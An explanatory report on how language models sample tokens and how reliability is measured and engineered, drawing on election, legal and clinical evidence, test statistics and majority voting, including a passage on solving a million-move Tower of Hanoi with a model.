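# Can probabilistic language models be deterministic and reliable, and can they become intelligent?

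## How a language model produces text, and what "deterministic" and "reliable" mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. A second, much simpler program picks one fragment and adds it to the passage, and the calculation starts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write this way. So do "agents", which are programs that companies build on the same models to take actions such as editing code or issuing refunds.

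Two well-known criticisms start from that picking step. The first is that a program that draws its words from a probability distribution can never be trusted where mistakes have serious consequences. The second goes further, claiming that a program that only predicts text can never be intelligent. Both depend on words that people use loosely, such as "random", "deterministic", "reliable" and "intelligent", so this report explains the mechanism before the arguments.

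### From text to probabilities

The fragments are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model therefore has a finite number of options at each step, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with every token added. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just twenty tokens.

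A forward pass is one run of the network's computation. The network turns the tokens of the passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and puts these through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position's vector, so the last position's final vector contains information from the whole passage. The program then compares that vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives better matches higher scores. These raw scores, called logits, can be negative and have no fixed sum.

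A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The formula first divides each score by $T$, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

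Suppose the passage so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the only possible next tokens are "Canberra" with a score of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "Melbourne" with 0. (The scores are invented, and each city counts as one token for simplicity.) At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so "Canberra" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about two thirds. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential, which raises the probability of "Canberra" to about 87%. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software handles this setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

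| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

At any temperature above zero, the program samples the next token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "Canberra", one from 0.665 to 0.910 gives "Sydney", and anything higher gives "Melbourne". A draw of 0.7 therefore produces "Sydney" at temperature 1, but the correct answer, "Canberra", at 0.5. Developers can also exclude less likely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With that total set to 0.9, top-p sampling would exclude "Melbourne" at temperature 1.

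None of these settings touches the scores. If training had left "Sydney" with the highest score, greedy decoding would print "Sydney" every single time.

The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the next forward pass starts from this longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation, so an early choice affects everything after it. In a chat, this may change the wording. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example of a customer-support agent, a few different tokens determine whether the software looks up an order or escalates the case.

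Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal argue that the network is not privately trying out different lines of reasoning at random. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens from the same loop, and a standard forward pass applies the same layers in the same order without branching. When an application does explore several lines of reasoning and compare them, its developers have added that procedure around the model.

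### Where chance enters

The forward pass is in principle a fixed function. The same tokens, the same stored numbers and the same arithmetic give the same scores.

The sampler adds randomness on purpose, but this randomness is repeatable. The "random" numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a value called a seed, so the same seed applied to the same probabilities yields the same text. To demonstrate this, Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, and samples from both with the same seed on an ordinary processor. The two outputs should be identical.

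The serving hardware adds unintended variation, because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on which other requests the machine is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is why commercial services can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. An agent's results can also vary because of events outside the model, such as a web page changing between runs or a database timing out, which fixing the random seed can't prevent.

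Users of the strongest models often cannot adjust the sampler. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons before answering, and it offers no way to switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and reasoning is always on for those models too. Customers can therefore no longer set the temperature to zero on these models.

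### Deterministic, accurate, reliable

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output may be bad. An accurate system is usually right. A consistent system gets the same result on repeated attempts, though it may take different steps to get there. A robust system keeps its performance when something harmless changes, such as the wording of a request. A calibrated system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

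Suppose we ask two models for the capital of Australia. One prints exactly "Sydney" every time, so it is deterministic but always wrong. The other prints "Canberra" on one run, "It's Canberra" on the next and a short paragraph about Canberra on a third, so it is reliable on this question even though it is not deterministic.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn such distinctions into measurements, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Their score for outcome consistency on a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time and 0.64 if the agent solves it 90% of the time. It scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, so the "Sydney" model would score 1.

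This is deliberate, since Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from accuracy. But in ordinary speech, and in most of the dispute about high-stakes use, "reliable" means consistently giving acceptable outputs, across repeated runs and harmless changes of wording. A system that always fails at a task is not reliable at it in this sense, although its failures are easy to plan around.

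Consistent failure also occurs in practice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analytical work, giving each agent three attempts at the same tasks. In one class of tasks ("B-divert"), 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The failures recurred from attempt to attempt, so more retries would probably have helped these agents little.

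To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reword each instruction five ways and compare the success rates. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". They evaluate an agent's confidence by measuring both calibration, which is whether confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is whether successes receive higher confidence than failures. Calibration isn't enough because a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check.

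In their experiments, 15 models ran five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever users could set it. Outcome consistency was still low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The result does not isolate the effect of hardware, because the reasoning models among the 15 offer no temperature setting and kept their defaults.

### Solved once, or solved every time

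Researchers have two standard measures for scoring repeated attempts, and their names are easy to confuse. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a test suite can identify the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test, added pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. The test mainly compares the final state of a database with the correct one and checks that the customer received the necessary information, so an agent can word its messages differently on every run without lowering its score.

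Take a task that an agent solves 90% of the time, with four independent attempts:

$$\text{pass@4} = 1 - (1 - 0.9)^4 = 0.9999 \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum4} = 0.9^4 = 0.6561$$

Both calculations describe the same agent. If a verifier (a procedure that accepts or rejects an output) can pick out a good attempt, four tries almost guarantee a solution. If instead four customers make the same request and each attempt counts, the chance that at least one customer gets the wrong result is roughly one in three.

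An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt averages 90%, and so does an agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Over four attempts at a task, the first agent has a 66% chance of succeeding every time (pass^4) and a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4). For the second agent, both figures are 90%, because retrying never changes its results. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the single-attempt score, too often from a single run.

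Researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimate of pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that success in every observed run does not establish a true success rate of one. For example, an agent that fails one time in ten will still succeed in all of ten runs about 35% of the time.

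*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, shows how far apart the two measures can lie for recent models. In one of its settings, three models made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks:

| Model | Solved at least once in 8 | Solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

Opus ranks last in the middle column and first in the right-hand one. The order in the middle column means little, because with 25 tasks the gap between 68% and 80% is only three tasks. The difference between the columns is harder to dismiss. *Bank-World* also notes that its figures estimate the chance that new attempts would all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed.

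### "Current architectures" and "intelligence"

People who argue about what "current architectures" can do are often talking about different systems. The simplest is a next-token predictor, a network trained on large amounts of text that only assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Developers usually train such a network further, rewarding good results, until it writes a useful chain of thought before answering. They may then build this reasoning model into a larger system with tools, memory and checks on its output. Developers now sell many of these parts with the model. OpenAI lists computer use and coordinating several agents among the features of GPT-6, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, at higher effort settings, sometimes starts subagents to review its work.

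A claim that is true of one of these objects may be false of another. For example, a system with a search tool can look things up, which a bare predictor cannot do. Similarly, if a system finds a proof with the help of a proof checker, that is little evidence of what the predictor inside it could have done alone.

"Intelligence" also has two meanings here. General intelligence is competence across the range of cognitive tasks people can do, including learning new ones. Calling a system genuinely intelligent is a stronger claim, that it understands rather than only performing as if it did. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is genuinely intelligent.

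Some people argue that probabilistic generation is unfit for high-stakes work, while others argue that engineers can build dependable systems from fallible models. On intelligence, some argue that predicting text cannot become intelligence, however fluent the text, while others argue that current architectures can reach general intelligence. A position on reliability does not commit anyone to a position on intelligence.

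## The view that probabilistic generation is unfit for high-stakes work

People who hold this view object that nobody can predict when a language model will be wrong, or how badly. They rarely claim that models are wrong most of the time. In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable*, the economist Gary Smith argues that a model may answer a question and then contradict itself seconds later when asked exactly the same thing, so a customer-service bot may give one customer a correct answer and the next an incorrect one. Smith does see a use for the models, citing the tax program TurboTax, which has a model write the text that users read but relies on experts for the calculations and the choice of questions.

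The AI researchers Asmelash Teka Hadgu and Timnit Gebru worry more about errors that nobody notices. Their example in Scientific American's *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare* is Whisper, an OpenAI speech-to-text program. Older programs misspelled words or got phrases wrong, and readers could often spot the errors. Whisper sometimes adds fluent text that nobody spoke. In one recording the speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black, which a clerk reading only the transcript would have no reason to doubt.

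Safety engineers hold a more exact version of this view. Before they let a system control something dangerous, they want a limit on how often it fails, an account of how it fails, and records that let an investigator reconstruct what happened. Rabanser and colleagues found that safety-critical fields set target probabilities for catastrophic failures, and that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically.

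A good average score provides none of these things. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. Researchers took 60 cases written by clinicians, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the 960 answers with the judgments of three physicians. The service did well on cases of moderate urgency, but it underrated 52% of true emergencies, where a mistake can kill, and overrated 65% of non-urgent cases.

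Hallucination rates have a similar defect. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out that the usual rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. A short test will mostly find the benign ones.

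Scientists who build simulations have a procedure for foreseeing failures, but nobody can yet apply all of it to a language model. Highfield (2026) explains in *How Science Works* that they check whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches the real system, then vary the uncertain inputs to see how much the answer changes. Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and their colleagues did this for CovidSim, an epidemic simulation that helped shape British lockdown policy in 2020. They counted 940 parameters, studied the 60 that looked most important, and found that 19 dominated the predictions. Each parameter had a known meaning, such as the time before an infected person becomes infectious. A large language model has billions of parameters, and engineers can't look up what each one means. Coveney and Edeling have published a method for estimating how uncertainty in a neural network's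 parameters affects some of its predictions, but nobody has yet shown that it detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

Varying outputs also make audits difficult. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* notes that outputs may vary between repeated queries and after model updates, which makes it harder to reproduce a decision and hold someone accountable for it. Even if a hospital logs every prompt and answer, an investigator may not be able to reproduce an answer from the log.

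Some critics add that small errors compound over long tasks, or that mathematical results rule out an error rate of zero, but the engineers' argument does not depend on either claim.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a hospital will accept a system only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Testers run it on $n$ cases drawn at random from real use, and it passes them all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the testers need so many cases that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

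$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This gives 2,995 cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and about 3 million for a limit of 1 in a million. A single failure raises the 2,995 to about 4,740.

It is also hard for a good system to get through this many cases without a failure. One that fails once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as the hospital requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through all 2,995. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28,000 cases. Testers can plan to allow some failures, but then they need more cases. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), software that recognizes stop signs must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images to meet the target.

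Official standards differ widely in the failure rates they allow. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has four levels. For a safety function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the lowest level allows up to a 1 in 10 chance of failure per demand, and the highest up to 1 in 10,000. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance (AC 25.1309-1B) sets the acceptable rate of a catastrophic failure condition at about one per billion flight hours. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, gives no universal figure and requires manufacturers to define and justify what risk is acceptable.

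| Requirement | Failure rate below | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1, on demand | 1 in 10 | 29 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 3, on demand | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 4, on demand | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 demands |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | about 1 in a billion per flight hour | about 3 billion flight hours |

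Aircraft manufacturers measure the failure rates of physical parts and add backups, so that several parts must fail together before the aircraft is in danger. They don't test an airliner system for 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years. For software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires evidence of how engineers wrote and checked the program, but doesn't assign a failure rate. For critical software, this evidence includes a trace from each requirement to the code and the tests that cover it. It would therefore be unfair to demand that developers prove a language model's failure rate by testing alone, since nobody proved flight software's that way. But the comparison also supports the critics, because nobody wrote a language model's stored numbers to satisfy particular requirements. Its developers therefore cannot supply such a trace and must rely more on testing.

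### Why old trials lose their value

A trial's results apply only to the conditions it represents. The stop-sign figures, for example, cover only public streets in Germany. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a method in which testers model how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, then either draw tests from that distribution or reweight the results to match it.

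A language model's failure rate can change with its users. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of election information, found that accuracy on general questions fell by 16 percent overall when researchers asked in Spanish, and every model did worse. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues for the broader claim in its title. If that is right, a hospital cannot assume that a failure rate measured at another hospital will apply to its own users.

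An update to the model might fix a hundred known errors but introduce a fault that affects 1 case in 500. The 2,995 clean trials of the old version contain no information about that fault, and testers need about 1,500 new trials for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Statisticians have developed ways to carry over some evidence from earlier, similar systems, but these require reasons to think that the new version is no worse than the old one. A customer who rents a model and cannot inspect what changed will struggle to give such reasons.

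### Evidence from elections, courts and clinics

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions about 63 close races. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or contained a factual error. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

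NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, reports that Claude's errors included registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the website and found similar results.

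In a second test, described in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district the address was in. False information in the guides often came from websites that the chatbots cited, and those sites appeared to contain AI-generated mistakes.

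For the courts, there is a count of cases involving AI fabrications but no rate. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by November 23, 2026. But new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

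The database omits fabrications that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, so the count cannot be used to estimate how often the models fail. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. But professional tools also fail. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. Fabrications sometimes also get into decisions. In April 2026 a court in Québec annulled an arbitration award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

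*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in Kenya. About half of the officers used a language model that gave advice as they wrote up each consultation. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. The difference was not significant, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician the estimate slightly favored the model. Independent reviewers linked none of the hospitalizations or deaths to the model.

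That is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. By the formula above, finding no attributed harms among 4,693 patients rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,600, with 95% confidence. This bound is optimistic because it treats patients of the same clinician as independent. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial does not establish equal safety, and that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

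### The comparison with people

Defenders reply that this standard would disqualify most professionals. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that "LLMs, like humans, need not be infallible to be useful," and proposes comparing the model alone, people alone, and people working with the model. The political scientist Yamil Velez makes a similar point about elections in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He would prefer chatbots to use a verified database, but says most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office instead of asking a chatbot. A study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that people who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as those who used search engines.

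*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same Kenyan clinics, compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that time, with the clinicians it advised. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the model's comments. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the model's responses and safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes. The measures differ slightly, because the first counts harmful advice and the second counts any safety concern. For serious problems alone, the figures are 2.5% and 9%.

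Although the model made fewer serious errors than the clinicians using it, it helped them less than it should have. Clinicians included 67 of its 115 harmful recommendations, at least in part, in their final notes, and using the model reduced or removed the risk in only 118 of the 547 notes that had raised concerns.

On other tasks, people do better than language models. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared 256 hospital records each from DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians, all for patients with acute poisoning. Reviewers found errors with high potential for harm in eight of DeepSeek's records (3.1%), five of ChatGPT's (2%) and two of the physicians' (0.8%). The counts are small, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Anyone defending the use of a model therefore has to compare it with the alternative separately for each task. That alternative may also be ordinary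 software, such as a program that looks up a polling place in an official database, which is much harder to outperform than a tired clerk.

Critics also reply that equal error rates do not mean equal risk. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have their own doctor, and each doctor has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a certain drug interaction. If the doctors' errors are independent, about ten clinics get it wrong, and a second opinion from another doctor will usually correct them. Now suppose all the clinics use one model, which has a 1% chance of getting the interaction wrong. The expected number of clinics in error is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. A second opinion from the same model may well repeat the mistake.

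A faulty model update could introduce the same new mistake in thousands of clinics on the same day. This rarely happens with human doctors, although their errors are not fully independent, since they share textbooks and guidelines. Professions also know from long experience which mistakes people typically make, such as slips late in a shift, and have developed routines to deal with them. A model's mistakes can be stranger. In the Kenyan records, the model interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

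The critics' argument about liability is weaker where a professional signs the work. A lawyer, for example, remains responsible for a draft whatever tool produced it. Courts have fined lawyers for invented citations, and in May 2026 Georgia's supreme court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. But a voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot has no such professional to hold responsible.

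### Randomness or unpredictable error

Much of this argument would also apply to a perfectly deterministic model. For instance, testers who draw a new test case for each trial need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, whether or not the system uses random numbers. Developers of software that recognizes stop signs face the same statistics, even though their software normally involves no sampling when it runs.

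Randomness makes more testing necessary when the dangerous inputs are few and known. Suppose a shutdown system must recognize ten specific situations. If it is deterministic and its inputs are identical each time, ten tests are enough. If it samples its response, testers need about 3,000 trials of each situation, or 30,000 in all, to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every situation. This is a good reason to require determinism in a reactor's protection system. It applies less to a chatbot, because users can phrase a request in more ways than anyone could test.

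Experiments also show that randomness and faults are separate problems. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent the same prompts to models many times and counted harmful responses. For one small Google model, the failure rate rose with temperature, to about 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, but harmful responses occurred at every temperature tested. The repeated runs also exposed failures that three or fewer samples could easily have missed. Sampling therefore makes a fault harder to find as well as somewhat more frequent.

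A single fixed answer can hide uncertainty. Highfield describes one scenario in which Coveney and Edeling's team ran CovidSim many times with varied inputs. The average death toll was almost double the figure from the single deterministic run in Imperial College London's influential report. The deterministic run was repeatable, but policymakers could not tell from it how much the result depended on uncertain assumptions.

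The objection is therefore mainly to errors that nobody can predict or bound, and randomness is one cause of them. Removing randomness would address Smith's complaint about contradictory answers and make failures easier to reproduce, but it would not correct a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

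## The view that dependable systems can be built from fallible models

Many engineers who work with language models accept that nobody can predict when a model will be wrong, but they object to judging the model alone. A finished product also contains ordinary programs, which can send the model the same question several times, look facts up in a database, or reject a bad answer before anyone sees it. They argue that safety depends on how often the whole system fails, and that it can fail far less often than the model inside it.

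Early computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes that often failed, so their designers faced a similar problem. In the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann treated error as an essential part of the design problem rather than an accident. He studied networks of simple parts that each sometimes give the wrong output. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) explain in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* that enough redundancy can push such a network's chance of error towards zero. One basic device takes three copies of a signal and passes on the value that at least two of them share. This works only if the parts fail rarely enough and independently of one another.

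Digital devices still rely on redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that bits get lost and flipped all the time, but error correction lets people treat computers as deterministic. They want error correction to do the same for language models.

This problem is easier than von Neumann's in one respect, because his vote-counting parts could fail like any others, whereas an ordinary program can count a language model's votes almost without error. But it is harder to make the errors independent, because every copy of a model has had the same training.

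### Majority voting

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. A program asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. That answer is right if all three votes are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

With five votes, the majority is right if at least three votes are:

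$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.991$$

Five votes therefore cut the error rate from 10% to less than 1%. A fully deterministic system would give the same answer five times, so voting needs the randomness that critics complain about or some other source of variation.

Voting helps less when the model repeats the same errors. Suppose the model is still right 90% of the time overall, but always gets 5% of questions wrong because it learned something false. Even if its other errors are independent, no number of votes can raise its accuracy above 95%. If all its errors repeat in this way, voting does not improve its accuracy.

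| Votes | All errors independent | Always wrong on 5% of questions | All errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% | 90% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 95% | 90% |

Voting can even reduce accuracy. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 35% of the time and the majority of five 32%. A user could easily mistake agreement on the wrong answer for confirmation.

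Developers can check whether a model's errors are independent by asking it each of a set of questions with known answers twice. On 10,000 questions, a model with a 10% rate of independent errors would be wrong both times on about 100. A model with the same overall error rate that is always wrong on 5% of questions, and errs at random on the rest, would be wrong both times on about 526. If errors coincide too often, developers can reword the question between votes or use several different models, although models that learned from similar text may have learned the same mistakes.

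### A million moves without an error

Voting is easier on small pieces of a task than on the whole. Answers to "which disk moves next?" will often match, but two long reports will almost never match word for word, so a program can't simply count them as votes for the same answer.

That question comes from the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle Meyerson and colleagues used in their experiment. A player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models had usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle for 20 disks with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before answering.

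Their system handles each move separately:

1. A program sends the model a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the reply if it has the wrong format or runs past 750 tokens.
4. The program collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
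5. The program puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

The third step matters more than it may seem. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones, because the model had often become confused and was going in circles. This confusion tended to recur on the same moves, producing shared errors that voting can't correct. Developers often write software to repair badly formatted answers, but when Meyerson and colleagues tried this, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than when they discarded such answers.

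To see why a lead of three is enough, suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and no voting ($k = 1$), the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without an error is practically zero. The chance rises to about 35% if the winner must lead by two votes, and to about 99.9% if the winner must lead by three.

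The cost per move also grows slowly as the puzzle gets longer. With a required lead of three, the program needs at least three replies per move, so the full run took more than 3.1 million replies. For 40 disks, which require about a trillion moves, a lead of five would give at least a 95% chance of success at the same error rate. The puzzle would be a million times longer, but each move would cost less than twice as much. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the total cost for several models before the run and found that GPT-4.1 mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models, including reasoning models, which would have been more expensive even if they never made a mistake.

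The system got every move right. Some moves needed many more votes than others, and one took 18 rounds. By the critics' formula, about a million moves without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate for moves of this kind is below roughly 1 in 350,000.

But few jobs consist of a million moves of one kind. The researchers supplied a strategy that gave every move exactly one right answer, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. Their method works only if the right answer is the model's most likely one at every step. If the model usually got even one step wrong, the vote would probably confirm the error and every later move would start from a wrong position. Meyerson and colleagues also got promising results in preliminary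 experiments where models split up the multiplication of large numbers themselves, but it is unknown whether most important work can be divided this way.

### Handing exact work to other programs

A calculator can already multiply large numbers, so developers often let a model call on other programs, known as tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a calculator followed by 48,271 × 9,356. The surrounding software recognizes the request, runs the calculator and adds the result, 451,623,476, to the text, and the model continues from there. The same method works for searching a database or running code. A model with such tools could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program, so it would have to get a few lines right instead of a million moves.

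Critics and engineers largely agree on this point. TurboTax, which Gary Smith praised, divides the work in a similar way.

Critics reply that the model still has to choose the tool and give it the right input. Suppose a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the patient weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. If the model enters 154 as the weight in kilograms, the calculator will do the arithmetic correctly but return 1,540 milligrams instead of 700. The model may also skip the tool and answer from memory.

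Engineers can reduce these risks with ordinary software. A dose calculator can require a unit with every weight and compare the result with the highest safe dose. A voting-information service can fetch the polling place from the official database every time and print it directly, so that the model can't invent one. Developers can also limit what an agent can do. An agent that needs a person's approval to refund more than $50 may still make mistakes, but no single refund it makes without approval can cost more than that. Such limits partly answer the critics' complaint that nobody can tell how bad a failure will be. None of these measures would catch a model that looks up the wrong patient and enters that patient's weight correctly.

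### Generating until a verifier accepts

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A system can then let the model try repeatedly and release only an answer that a verifier accepts. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. With a perfect verifier, the system may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer.

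An imperfect verifier is riskier than it looks, because repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to get through. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also 1% of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.01(1-p)}{p + 0.01(1-p)}$$

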